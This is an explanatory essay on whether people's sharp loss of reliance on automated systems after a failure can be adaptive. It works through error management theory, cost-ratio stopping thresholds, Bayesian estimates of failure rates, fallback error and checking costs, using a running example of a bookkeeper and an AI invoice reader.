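# Error management theory and the case for asymmetric distrust of automation

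## What is the claim that distrust of automation can be adaptive?

People who see an automated system fail often use it much less, even when its record is good. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion* when the system performs better than the available alternative, and the paper that introduced the term treats it as an error. But if wrongly relying on a machine does more harm than wrongly doing without it, a person who backs off quickly may do better overall, even while making more mistakes. This argument draws on evolutionary psychology, evolutionary medicine and research on simple decision rules.

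Suppose a commuter's traffic-sensitive GPS has picked a good route several dozen times. One morning it sends her on a detour, she arrives 20 minutes late, and she stops using it after learning that her usual road was clear. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes a similar thought experiment and adds that a driver who made the same bad guess unaided would probably shrug it off and keep trusting her own judgement. The pattern also appears where the stakes are higher. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites a study of an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, in which one pilot thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In the experiments of *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a failure changed people's trust considerably more than a success did.

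### Trust, reliance and the two errors

The commuter does two things that are easy to confuse: she lowers her opinion of the GPS, and she stops following it. Trust is a person's expectation that a system will perform well when something is at stake, and reliance is using or following its output. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) explains that some philosophers reserve the word "trust" for persons, because only persons have good will or commitments to honour. On that view, people merely rely on machines. This dispute doesn't affect the argument about costs, since a GPS can send a driver the wrong way under either definition of trust.

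People's trust in an AI system often doesn't match their reliance on it. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, and others who call AI untrustworthy but still revise their moral judgements on its advice. In the experiment reported in *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants went through a phase in which the AI misclassified things. Once the errors stopped, their reported reliance returned to its initial level, but their reported trust did not recover. A low trust score after a failure is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped using the system.

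Reliance can go wrong in two ways:

| | The system works | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The person relies on it** | Benefit of automation | Misplaced trust |
| **The person declines** | Misplaced distrust | Loss avoided |

The terms for the two kinds of error vary. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom *In AI We Trust* quotes, writes of "misplaced trust" and "misplaced mistrust" between people. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) draws on, includes "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect AI advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Writers who prefer "false positive" and "false negative" have to say whether they are trying to detect a good system or a danger, because the choice reverses the labels.

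Whether declining to use the system was an error depends on the fallback, a complication the table does not show. The fallback is whatever the person did instead: she used her own judgement, used someone else's, or did nothing. Misplaced distrust means declining when the system would have done better than the fallback. But a forecast can miss its target and still be closer than a human's would have been. Relying on it then counts as misplaced trust because the forecast failed, even though declining would have been worse. Any estimate of the harm from misplaced trust therefore has to subtract the harm the fallback would have caused on the same occasion.

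### Three theories made for other purposes

Error management theory began with courtship. Men tend to see more sexual interest in women than women themselves report, which researchers had earlier attributed to upbringing or the media. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, proposed that this was the less harmful mistake over evolutionary history, because a failed advance wasted some of a man's time while a missed opportunity lost him a chance to reproduce. Selection would favour a bias toward the less harmful error even if it made errors more frequent. The same reasoning led them to a new prediction that is closer to the case of machines. They predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment, because believing a false promise could leave a woman raising a child alone. Among 217 undergraduates, women rated men's inclination to avoid commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point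 scale, while men rated other men's at 3.96. That fits the prediction, though men's opinion of other men is a rough guide to the truth. Haselton and Buss also explained why women's scepticism did little harm. A man who was truly committed would show it again, and more often, whereas a GPS that its owner has deleted can't show that it is reliable.

The smoke detector principle comes from medicine. Pain, fever, cough and anxiety seem to cause far more suffering than necessary, since doctors can block them with drugs, usually without harm. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls applying signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, to this puzzle. He could not at first believe the result, which was that false alarms should vastly outnumber real ones when a defence does little harm and the danger is grave. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018)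 gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. If an attack would do a hundred times as much harm as running away, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion exceeds one in a hundred. This calculation assumes that running gives complete protection.

Ecological rationality grew out of the study of heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer borrow Herbert Simon's image of mind and environment as the two blades of a pair of scissors, and ask how people with little time and knowledge manage to decide well. One example is the rule "if you recognise only one of two tennis players, bet on that one". Novices' collective recognition picked the winner in 72% of men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, compared with 69% for the experts' ratings. The rule works because people talk about winners,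 and it would fail in a sport where they did not. On this view, a decision rule is rational to the degree that it suits the environment where it is used, and "stop after a failure" may be rational in this sense.

These ideas fit together imperfectly, because the tennis rule gets more answers right with less information, whereas error management justifies getting more answers wrong if the extra errors do little harm. In *Adaptive rationality*, Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) classify heuristics and error management effects separately in their taxonomy of biases, but they allow that some heuristics have an error management component. "Stop after a failure" would have to be one of those heuristics.

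### The claim in four premises

Applied to machines, the argument runs like this:

1. Misplaced trust and misplaced distrust differ in cost.
2. Misplaced trust is the costlier of the two.
3. The fallback is safe, so that a person who declines to rely on the system does not run into a comparable danger by declining.
4. A strong reaction to failure prevents enough misplaced trust to outweigh the misplaced distrust it adds, and so lowers the total cost.

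Where all of this holds, it is adaptive to cut back sharply after a failure, even on a system that usually works.

The claim plainly does not hold everywhere. The commuter lost 20 minutes by following a bad detour, but she can lose 20 minutes just as easily by ignoring a good one, so her case gives no reason to think that either error is worse. A pilot who has lost track of the terrain and turns the system off has nothing left to prevent a crash. The claim looks more promising for health advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) points out that a health worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, and adds that in such settings "being conservative is usually safe". The "usually" matters, because a worker who ignores a correct warning about a dose is not being conservative in any sense that helps the patient.

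Unequal costs alone do not support the premise about strong reactions, because they are a reason for caution from the first day, before anything has gone wrong. A failure is a reason for someone to change what she does only if it is also evidence of something new, for instance that the system is worse than she thought or that conditions have shifted. One bad route after several dozen good ones provides little evidence of this kind.

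The premises are also only about reliance. They do not require anyone to think worse of the machine than the evidence warrants, although McKay and Efferson say the "genuinely novel claim" of error management theory is about distorted beliefs of this kind.

### What "adaptive" can mean

In its strictest sense, "adaptive" means that natural selection produced the reaction. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, set three conditions for this: over evolutionary history, people had to judge under uncertainty, the judgement had to affect fitness repeatedly, and one error had to harm fitness more than the other. Reliance on software cannot meet these conditions because software did not exist then. Selection could have shaped a broader wariness, perhaps of unreliable partners, that people now extend to machines. Someone would then have to show that this wariness exists, that it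 has the marks of an adaptation, and that machines trigger it. A good sign of adaptation would be a bias that changes when the ancestral stakes change, as when Haselton and Buss predicted that men would read their own sisters' intentions correctly. *The Embodied Hijack* gives a reason to doubt that machines trigger the wariness, since artificial systems now strain the conditions that once made human expectations about agents reliable.

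A reaction can also be adaptive in the sense that people learn it from experience. They grow wary of a system after its failures seriously harm them, and relax after it serves them well. Showing this requires following the same people over time and finding that their wariness changes with the harm they experience. The evolved and learned senses can overlap. *Disruption of Epistemic Trust in Borderline Personality Disorder* discusses mistrust of other people as a response to childhood maltreatment, and suggests error management theory as the evolutionary explanation for this response. The paper is about trust between humans, but it is easy to imagine a similar account for machines.

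Distrust of automation can also be adaptive in the sense that it reduces the total harm from errors in the setting where people now show it, whatever its origin. Establishing this requires knowing how often the system and the fallback fail and how much harm each error does, but it requires no evidence about evolutionary history. The four premises concern only this present usefulness. A disposition that helped foragers can be disastrous in a cockpit, so usefulness can't be inferred from origin. Haselton and colleagues make the same point in general terms when they list exposing conflicts between old adaptations and present demands as a benefit of their approach.

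### The case for calling it a mistake

In their subtitle, Dietvorst and colleagues say that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 forecasting studies found that algorithms outperformed human judges, and a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies found that they did so by 10% on average. If the algorithm is the better forecaster, replacing it with a worse one reduces accuracy, even after people have seen it make an error. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants tended to drop it anyway, some after watching it beat the human, even though they earned a fixed bonus for each accurate forecast.

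Across seven pre-registered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. Someone who acts on a false belief about a machine is making a mistake in the ordinary sense, even if it has minor consequences.

When all errors are equally harmful, the more accurate forecaster is the better choice, and the adaptive argument cannot justify abandoning it. So the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues do not refute the claim for settings where one kind of error is far more harmful than the other. But defenders of the claim still have to explain why people abandon the more accurate forecaster even when doing so has no benefit. Perhaps people carry over a habit that serves them well elsewhere, although plain misjudgement is the simpler explanation.

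### Who has argued it

Few writers have made the adaptive argument about machines outright. The closest is probably Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an independent researcher's model of a worker who checks AI drafts for defects. Let κ be the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, and suppose the worker believes that the AI errs *m* times less often than it does. She checks too little, and once the damage from missed defects enters the sum, her expected loss per task is

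κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

as long as she still checks something. With κ at 5 minutes, underestimating the error rate tenfold costs her 33.5 minutes. Overestimating it tenfold (*m* = 1/10) costs about 7. Hence Lijo's advice to "be wrong in the paranoid direction".

This advice is about how long someone who keeps using the tool should check, and it does not justify dropping the tool after a failure. The asymmetry also has a different source from the one in the four premises. The harm from a missed defect does not appear in the formula, because a worker who faces more harmful defects already checks for longer. Overconfidence is harmful here because missed defects increase in proportion to her misjudgement, while the checking time she saves grows only with its logarithm.

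Other defences of distrust have little to do with unequal errors. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, think distrust is justified when someone uses a system against a person's interests, even if the system has not failed. An example is a health insurer that scores customers' risk of illness in order to raise their premiums. In Weitzner's model (*Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, 2024), low-skill workers sometimes override a good algorithm because following it would reflect badly on their ability. This is fully rational for the worker but inefficient overall. A review by Burton and colleagues is closer to the theme. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists five headings from that review, one of which is "divergent rationalities".

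No study appears to have tested all four premises of the claim together on people using a real system. Its defenders have to assemble it from separate literatures, and its core theories were developed to explain courtship, fevers and quick guesses rather than the use of machines.

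## How do unequal error costs decide when to stop relying on a machine?

The premises about unequal costs imply that a person does better to stop relying on a machine once its chance of failing exceeds a threshold. If her only options are to rely or to decline, that threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. The arithmetic also shows how much the argument assumes about the fallback and about whether she can check the machine's work.

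### The stopping threshold

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI tool that reads figures off invoices and enters them in the accounts. Each correct entry saves her a minute of typing. If she lets a wrong entry through, she later spends 33 minutes finding and fixing it, which is 32 minutes more than typing the invoice herself would have taken. Assume for now that she never makes a typing mistake.

Let *T* be the cost of misplaced trust (32 minutes), *D* the cost of misplaced distrust (1 minute), and *p* the probability that the tool will fail on the next invoice. If she relies on the tool, she loses *T* whenever it fails, which costs her *pT* on average. If she declines, she loses *D* whenever the tool would have been right, which costs her (1 − *p*)*D* on average. Relying is therefore cheaper when

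*pT* < (1 − *p*)*D*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*D* + *T*) < *D*, and so

*p* < *D*/(*D* + *T*) = 1/(1 + *z*)

where *z* = *T*/*D* is the cost ratio. The right-hand side is the stopping threshold. The bookkeeper's *z* is 32, so her threshold is 1/33, or about 3.0%. In everyday terms, the tool is worth using as long as it gets more than *z* invoices right for each one it gets wrong.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, derive the same ratio from four payoffs. The cost of an error is the loss it causes plus the gain that the right choice would have brought.

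The threshold falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly:

| Cost ratio (*z*) | Stopping threshold | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | |
| 3 | 25% | 25 points |
| 9 | 10% | 15 points |
| 99 | 1% | 9 points |

Raising the cost ratio between the two errors from 1 to 3 lowers the threshold by 25 percentage points, while raising it from 9 to 99 lowers it by only 9. McKay and Efferson conclude that small asymmetries have the largest marginal effect, so explaining cautious behaviour doesn't usually require a large difference in costs. Their own model allows for people not always picking the better option, so they ask how strongly someone must believe that she faces the costlier error before she avoids it at least nine times in ten. At the noise level they use as an example, her belief must be about 1.7 times as strong as the simple formula requires (43% instead of 25%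 when one error is three times as costly as the other), but the curve has the same shape.

This result is in percentage points, which can mislead when the machine is reliable. If a tool fails 2% of the time, raising *z* from 1 to 9 lowers the threshold by 40 points, to 10%, and she should still use the tool. Raising *z* from 9 to 99 lowers the threshold by only 9 more points, to 1%, but now she should stop using it. The more reliable the machine, the larger the asymmetry needed to justify dropping it.

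Someone with a very low threshold for acting can look absurdly suspicious even when they know the true odds. McKay and Efferson imagine a man who will approach a woman if he sees even a 1% chance of success, and who knows that 2% of women are receptive. He approaches every woman he meets, and 98% of them turn him down. Likewise, a user who won't rely on a tool with a 1% or greater chance of failure should always decline one that fails 2% of the time, even though it would be right the other 98%.

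### The same formula in biology and medicine

The smoke detector principle also leads to this threshold. In Nesse's lion example, running costs 100 calories (*C*<sub>R</sub>) and an attack costs 10,000 (*C*<sub>D</sub>), so running is worthwhile once the chance of a lion exceeds *C*<sub>R</sub>/*C*<sub>D</sub>.

To translate this, let the machine's failure be the lion and let declining be the flight. An animal that runs from a harmless noise wastes *C*<sub>R</sub>, so *D* = *C*<sub>R</sub> = 100. An animal that stays when there is a lion loses *C*<sub>D</sub>, but it saves the calories it would have spent running, so *T* = *C*<sub>D</sub> − *C*<sub>R</sub> = 9,900. Then

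*D*/(*D* + *T*) = *C*<sub>R</sub>/(*C*<sub>R</sub> + *C*<sub>D</sub> − *C*<sub>R</sub>) = *C*<sub>R</sub>/*C*<sub>D</sub> = 1/100

The cost ratio is 99, as in the last row of the table. The bookkeeper's case has the same structure, where a minute of typing corresponds to fleeing and a 33-minute repair corresponds to being caught by the lion.

Pauker and Kassirer devised a medical version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), the doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Here *B*/*H* takes the place of *z*. Few doctors use the rule, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones they actually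 apply.

Djulbegovic and colleagues think part of this gap comes from double counting. The formula is valid only if the probability and the costs are independent, and they are not if doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent. It is easy to make a similar mistake with machines. If *p* counts every wrong output, then *T* has to be the average cost of a wrong output, including the many that do no damage. Someone who takes *p* from a tool's overall error rate and *T* from the worst error she has heard of will set *z* much too high.

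The costs of each error also differ from person to person. In the medical version, if one patient minds a treatment's side effects twice as much as another does, that patient's threshold for accepting it is twice as high. Likewise, two people who agree on a tool's failure rate can disagree about using it without either being wrong.

Whether a low threshold makes most refusals mistakes depends on how well people can tell a likely failure from a likely success. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse works through a case in which the danger would do 1,000 times as much harm as the defence, and the sounds of danger overlap moderately with harmless ones. Half of all responses are false alarms if the two kinds of sound are equally common, and 89% are if only one sound in ten comes from a real danger. The probability *p* depends on the occasion as well as the machine, so a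 bookkeeper who notices that the tool struggles with handwritten invoices can stop using it for those and keep using it for printed ones. A failure on a handwritten invoice is then a weak reason to give up the tool altogether.

### When one failure is enough

People have to estimate an overall failure rate from experience. A standard method, dating back to Laplace, starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, and updates it after each result. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on the logic of induction, gives the formulas. After *n* successes and no failures, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If one of the *n* attempts failed, it is *n*/(*n* + 2).

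Suppose the tool has read 48 invoices correctly. The estimated chance of success is 49/50, so the estimated failure rate is 2.0%. It then gets the next invoice wrong, which lowers the estimated chance of success to 49/51 and raises the estimated failure rate to 3.9%. The bookkeeper, whose threshold is 3.0%, should rely on the tool until this failure and then stop. A colleague who can repair a wrong entry in five minutes has a *z* of 4 and a threshold of 20%, so she should keep using it.

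A sharp drop in reliance is not in itself evidence that someone has misjudged the machine. After one error in 49 attempts, the bookkeeper goes from using the tool on every invoice to using it on none, even though her estimate of the tool's reliability has fallen by less than two percentage points. Her behavior changes abruptly because she has only two options, to use the tool or not.

This is probably the best case for the claim that cutting back after a failure can be adaptive, but it applies less widely than it seems to. After 48 successes, a single failure reverses the decision only if *z* is between 24.5 and 49. If *z* is lower, she should continue. If it is higher, she should not have been relying on the tool even before the failure, because 48 successes were too few to justify the risk. In general, the range after *n* successes runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* + 1. After 480 successes,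 one failure justifies stopping only for someone whose *z* is between about 240 and 481, so the bookkeeper, whose *z* is 32, should keep using the tool. A strong reaction to one failure therefore suits people who know a machine only slightly, and it becomes harder to justify as the good record gets longer.

The decision also matters less when the estimate is close to the threshold. Relying on the tool saved the bookkeeper an average of 20 seconds per invoice before the failure, but adds an average of 18 seconds after it. She is right to stop, but she wouldn't lose much time by stopping a little late.

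Stopping need not be permanent either. If she still sees the tool's output while she types the invoices herself, 16 more correct readings in a row would bring its estimated failure rate back under 3.0%.

The result depends on her initial beliefs. Suppose she already had evidence from elsewhere equivalent to seeing the tool fail on 10 of 1,000 invoices. Her estimate of its failure rate would be 0.95% after the 48 successes and would rise to only 1.05% after the failure, so she should keep using the tool.

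The opposite happens if she thought the tool might be perfect. *From Hume to Jaynes* describes a prior that Jeffreys proposed, which gives a 50% chance to a universal law (here, "the tool never fails") and spreads the rest evenly over all other rates. After 48 successes, the probability that the tool never fails is 98%, and the estimated chance of a failure on the next invoice is only 0.04%. One failure refutes the law and leaves only the uniform prior, under which the estimate is 3.9%, about a hundred times higher. A person with this prior should stop relying on the tool after the failure if her *z* is between 24.5 and about 2,500. Someone who expects machines to be flawless is therefore consistent in reacting strongly to their first mistake, though it was hardly reasonable to give a commercial invoice reader an even chance of being perfect.

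All these estimates assume that the failure rate never changes. If the tool received an update eight invoices ago and she thinks the older results no longer count, one failure after eight successes gives an estimate of 18%.

### When the fallback also errs

The examples so far have assumed that the bookkeeper makes no typing errors and that running gives complete protection from the lion. *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* gives a fuller version of Nesse's rule, which uses the harm without the defence minus the harm with it. If running only halves the lion's average damage, the probability of a lion above which running is worth its 100 calories rises from 1% to 2%.

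For machines the correction is often much larger, because the usual fallback is a person doing the same task with some error rate of her own. Let *m* be the machine's failure rate, *h* the fallback's error rate, *L* the loss from an error by either, and *e* the extra effort that the fallback takes. Relying costs *mL* on average and declining costs *hL* + *e*. So she should rely on the machine when

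*mL* < *hL* + *e*, or *m* < *h* + *e*/*L*

If the fallback never errs, this reduces to *m* < *e*/*L*, which is Nesse's rule again. If it errs 8% of the time, the thresholds look very different:

| Loss from an error, relative to the effort of the fallback | Threshold if the fallback never errs | Threshold if it errs 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 18% |
| 100 times | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 8.1% |

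If the person who takes over from the machine never errs, the error rate at which she should stop relying on it falls toward zero as the stakes rise, so any machine that ever fails eventually becomes too dangerous to use. If she errs 8% of the time, that threshold never falls below 8%. As the stakes rise, the effort the machine saves matters less, until all that matters is whether the machine errs more often than she does. Higher stakes don't justify special distrust of the machine, because her own errors cause the same high loss.

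The fallback's error rate also limits the cost ratio, *z*. If the machine and the person err independently, then when the machine fails, declining would still have led to an error 8% of the time, which lowers *T*. When the machine works, declining exposes her to the same 8% risk, which raises *D*. However large *L* is, *z* cannot exceed (1 − *h*)/*h*, which is 11.5 when *h* is 8%. A *z* of 32 is possible only if the fallback errs less than about 3% of the time. Knowing that "a mistake could be fatal" in some setting therefore indicates that *L* is large but isn't enough to determine *z*.

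If the bookkeeper misreads 8% of invoices herself and each of her mistakes also takes 33 minutes to repair, her threshold rises from 3.0% to 11%. One failure after 48 successes no longer comes close to justifying a stop. Under the uniform prior, it would take six failures in a row. (Well before that she might suspect that something had broken.)

The case for distrust holds again if the machine's errors are worse than the person's. Suppose that a mistake by the tool takes 99 minutes to repair, perhaps because it looks plausible and nobody notices it for weeks, while one of her own still takes 33. Then declining the tool takes her 0.08 × 33 + 1 = 3.64 minutes on average, and she should rely on it only if it fails less than 3.64/99, or 3.7%, of the time. She should use it at a failure rate of 2.0% but stop at 3.9%, even though it would still err only about half as often as she does. So the adaptive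 argument can hold even when the fallback is imperfect, but its defenders have to show that the machine's errors do more harm per error than the ones they would replace, not just that they are serious.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures in a system. It requires the miss and false alarm rates of both, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and the frequency of failures.

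More recent work on AI advice uses the inequality with *h* and *e* to explain the opposite problem, overreliance on AI. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the task herself, which takes effort. In one example, the person never errs, a right answer gains one unit, a wrong answer loses one, and the effort of solving the task uses up half a unit. She should still accept any recommendation that has at least a 75% chance of being right, because the extra accuracy from solving the task herself wouldn't justify the effort.

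A fully informed and rational worker will follow an AI that is less accurate than she is, as long as the difference is smaller than *e*/*L*. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, call this a misalignment of incentives. They tried to correct it in an experiment with 180 people, who classified distorted images with AI advice and could each earn up to £1.80. One group received a bonus for solving an image correctly without the AI, but only where the AI's confidence was low. These participants over-relied on the AI less, and the combined accuracy of human and AI improved. A flat bonus on every image led people to pursue it at the expense of good answers. The experiment shows that reliance responds to the costs in the formula, but not that people stop relying on the AI at the formula's threshold. The losses at stake were also only a few pence.

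By the same algebra, people should give up a machine readily when its errors do serious harm and the fallback is accurate and takes almost no effort. If the fallback is tiring or error-prone, they should tolerate many failures before switching to it.

### Checking as a third option

People who use a machine can often check its output before deciding whether to accept it, as the bookkeeper can by comparing the tool's entry with the invoice. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, explain when checking should matter most. They modelled prey animals that can evolve a greater readiness to flee, sharper senses, or both. The best bias toward fleeing or staying depended on the difference between the costs of the two errors, while the best investment in the senses depended on the sum of those costs. When both errors are costly,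 better detection helps more than leaning one way, because it reduces both errors instead of reducing one by adding to the other.

Let *V* be the cost of checking an output. Suppose first that a check always reveals a failure, and that the person then does the task herself just as if she had declined at the start. Checking costs her *V* whether the machine was right or wrong. It beats relying when *V* < *pT* and beats declining when *V* < (1 − *p*)*D*. So checking is the best option when *p* lies between

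*V*/*T* and 1 − *V*/*D*

If the bookkeeper needs 12 seconds to compare an entry with the invoice, *V* is 0.2 minutes. With *T* at 32 and *D* at 1 (again assuming she makes no typing errors), she should check whenever the failure rate is between 0.6% and 80%.

Both of her estimates, 2.0% before the failure and 3.9% after it, are well inside this range, so she should have been checking all along and should keep checking now. When she could not check, the same failure justified abandoning the tool. Easy checking therefore removes most of the case for dropping it, even when one error is much worse than the other.

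When checking is slower, the failure can change what she should do. If comparing an entry takes 48 seconds, she should check entries when the error rate is between 2.5% and 20%. She should therefore accept them unchecked at 2.0% and begin checking at 3.9%. She reacts to the failure, as she should under the adaptive argument, but keeps using the tool.

Several fields have arrived at this rule with two cutoffs. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* recommends that doctors withhold treatment when the probability of disease is low, treat without further testing when it is high, and test only in between. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives the same rule for the output of AI models that reason step by step. An automatic check that uses few resources scores each answer, and a reliable check that uses many is worth running only when that score falls in the middle. Kuhle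 (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, applies the rule to readers of scientific papers, who ignore authors with a poor reputation, trust those with a very good one and verify the rest. In Kuhle's model, the middle range disappears when the cost of checking reaches *TD*/(*T* + *D*). For the bookkeeper this is 58 seconds, almost as long as she would take to type the invoice herself.

The important comparison, then, is between the cost of checking and the cost of doing the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, concludes that a tool pays for itself even if staff review all its output, provided that checking is much cheaper than producing the output. This is true of extracting fields from documents. In work that is mostly judgement, checking an answer takes nearly as long as reaching one, so the tool does not pay for itself.

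Checks also miss things. If a check catches only a share *q* of failures, then someone who checks still loses *T* on the others, and her average cost becomes *V* + *p*(1 − *q*)*T*. Comparing this with the other two options gives new limits:

| Share of failures the check catches | Accept unchecked below | Decline above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.69% | 19% |
| 50% | 1.25% | 4.7% |

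The lower limit barely changes, but the upper limit falls sharply because missed failures are so costly. At a failure rate of 3.9%, the bookkeeper should still check the tool's work even if she catches only half of its mistakes, but one more failure would take her past the upper limit. The adaptive argument is therefore more plausible for machines whose errors are hard to spot.

A check can also raise a false alarm. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper about AI agents that act on stored information, shows that a check that can be wrong in either direction is worthless unless its result could change the decision. If the estimated chance that an entry is wrong is 3.9%, passing a check that is right 90% of the time lowers that chance to 0.45%. This is well below the bookkeeper's threshold of 3.0%, so she can accept the entry. Passing a check that is right only 55% of the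 time lowers the chance to just 3.2%. She would have to decline the entry whatever that check showed, so she shouldn't bother running it.

People can usually catch more errors by checking more carefully, up to a point. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that each further gain in detection takes more effort than the last, because the first look finds the obvious errors and the rest require recomputing the result or asking an expert. It may then be best to check only partially, which lets some errors through even when the user does everything right.

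Each check also becomes harder to justify as the number of outputs grows, because it uses attention that another output needs. This produces the main result in Kuhle's model. When AI makes papers easier to write, readers have more of them to verify but no more time, so they verify a narrower range. They stop reading unknown authors and stop checking established ones. A bookkeeper whose tool suddenly handles ten times as many invoices is in a similar position. Once she no longer has time to check the tool's output, she can only accept or decline it, and a single failure can again be enough to make her stop relying on the tool. Kuhle also describes the opposite case, in which AI reduces the attention needed to check a paper faster than it reduces the effort needed to write one, and readers verify more.

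## Do unequal costs justify distrustful beliefs or only cautious choices?

The bookkeeper who gave up her invoice tool after one error judged the tool correctly, and unequal costs gave her a reason to act cautiously. Believing that the tool failed more often than the evidence suggested would have needed a separate justification, because unequal costs don't support that belief.

### Accurate beliefs are usually enough

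McKay and Efferson built their critique of error management theory on this distinction. A choice bias is a tendency to make one kind of error more often than the other. A belief bias, by their standard, is a systematic departure from what someone would believe after correctly updating on the evidence by Bayes' rule. The bookkeeper has a choice bias but no belief bias. Once she stops using the tool, all her errors are cases of misplaced distrust, yet her beliefs are accurate.

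How often someone uses a machine does not show whether their choices are biased either. Suppose an AI system's suggestions are right 90% of the time and a doctor accepts half of them at random. Although she accepts and rejects equally often, out of 100 suggestions she rejects about 45 good ones and accepts only about 5 bad ones.

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) conflates belief with behaviour. McKay and Efferson quote its definition of adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, anyone who carries an umbrella believes it will rain. The paper's central prediction is that selection should favour a bias toward the less costly error. Under this definition, the prediction is correct but not new, because it already follows from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk.

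One of their examples is the sound of an approaching object. Expecting it too early does less harm than too late, so they think selection should have favoured early estimates. McKay and Efferson reply that knowing when the object will arrive and getting ready ahead of time would be better still.

The difference matters whenever an output looks suspicious. If odd formatting is five times as common in the tool's wrong entries as in its right ones, and 2% of all entries are wrong, an oddly formatted entry has about a 9% chance of being wrong. The bookkeeper should decline it, because 9% is well above her threshold of 3.0%, but she should not believe that it is wrong. That belief would ignore how rare wrong entries are. McKay and Efferson describe the same mistake in an airport guard who searches every passenger dressed like a typical terrorist, without considering how few passengers are terrorists.

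A distorted belief can also do harm that a low threshold does not. Someone who sets her threshold according to the costs and also exaggerates the failure rate counts the costs twice. If the tool fails on 1% of invoices but the bookkeeper believes it fails on 4%, she stops using it and loses about 40 seconds per invoice.

Beliefs also affect more than one decision. Suppose the same tool warns her when the firm is about to pay an invoice twice, and that ignoring a correct warning costs far more than looking into a false one. The cautious choice is then to heed the tool. An accurate estimate of its reliability helps her with both tasks, whereas an exaggerated failure rate makes her check its entries carefully but also dismiss warnings she should look into.

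### When a distorted belief could help

McKay and Efferson think that error management theory can still justify biased beliefs, but only if something prevents people from forming accurate ones, an assumption that Haselton and Nettle left out. Correct updating might need too much neural circuitry, for instance, or good judgement in one domain might worsen judgement in another. If beliefs are going to be inaccurate anyway, it is better that they lead to the less harmful error.

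The suggestion about competing domains is hard to reconcile with evolutionary psychology, whose proponents usually picture the mind as a set of specialised modules. If a module works independently, selection should be able to perfect it without spoiling the others. The resources the circuitry requires are therefore the more natural explanation for evolutionary psychologists, though McKay and Efferson leave it to others to test.

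A belief bias could also stand in for a threshold that someone is unable to adjust. Imagine another bookkeeper who uses any tool that she thinks is more likely to be right than wrong, whatever the stakes, so that her threshold is stuck at 50%. She would still make the right choices if she multiplied the odds of failure by the cost ratio:

perceived odds of failure = *z* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

These odds exceed 1 exactly when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *z*), which is the correct stopping threshold. With *z* at 32, she would think that the tool failed 40% of the time when its estimated failure rate was 2.0%, and 57% of the time when it was 3.9%. She would therefore use the tool before its error and stop using it afterwards, as her accurate colleague does. But this distortion works for only one cost ratio. If repairs became quicker, she would have to believe the tool was more reliable, although nothing about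 the tool had changed.

In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues list reasons why selection might have produced biased beliefs instead of cautious habits, such as always looking before crossing a road. People often lack reliable statistics on how frequent and how harmful each error is, and working out the best choice from them takes effort and can go wrong. A biased belief might also require fewer biological resources, allow faster reactions, or be easier to build from existing mental machinery. It could also be a local peak, a solution that evolution could improve on only by first passing through worse ones.

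Most of these reasons explain how a biased belief could have arisen but don't justify holding one today. The obstacles evolution faced are irrelevant to a person deciding whether to use an invoice reader, and a log of the tool's errors would supply the missing statistics. The need for speed is more relevant today, since a pilot with three seconds to react can't do the arithmetic. But she can train herself to pull up whenever the ground alarm sounds and still know that many alarms are false.

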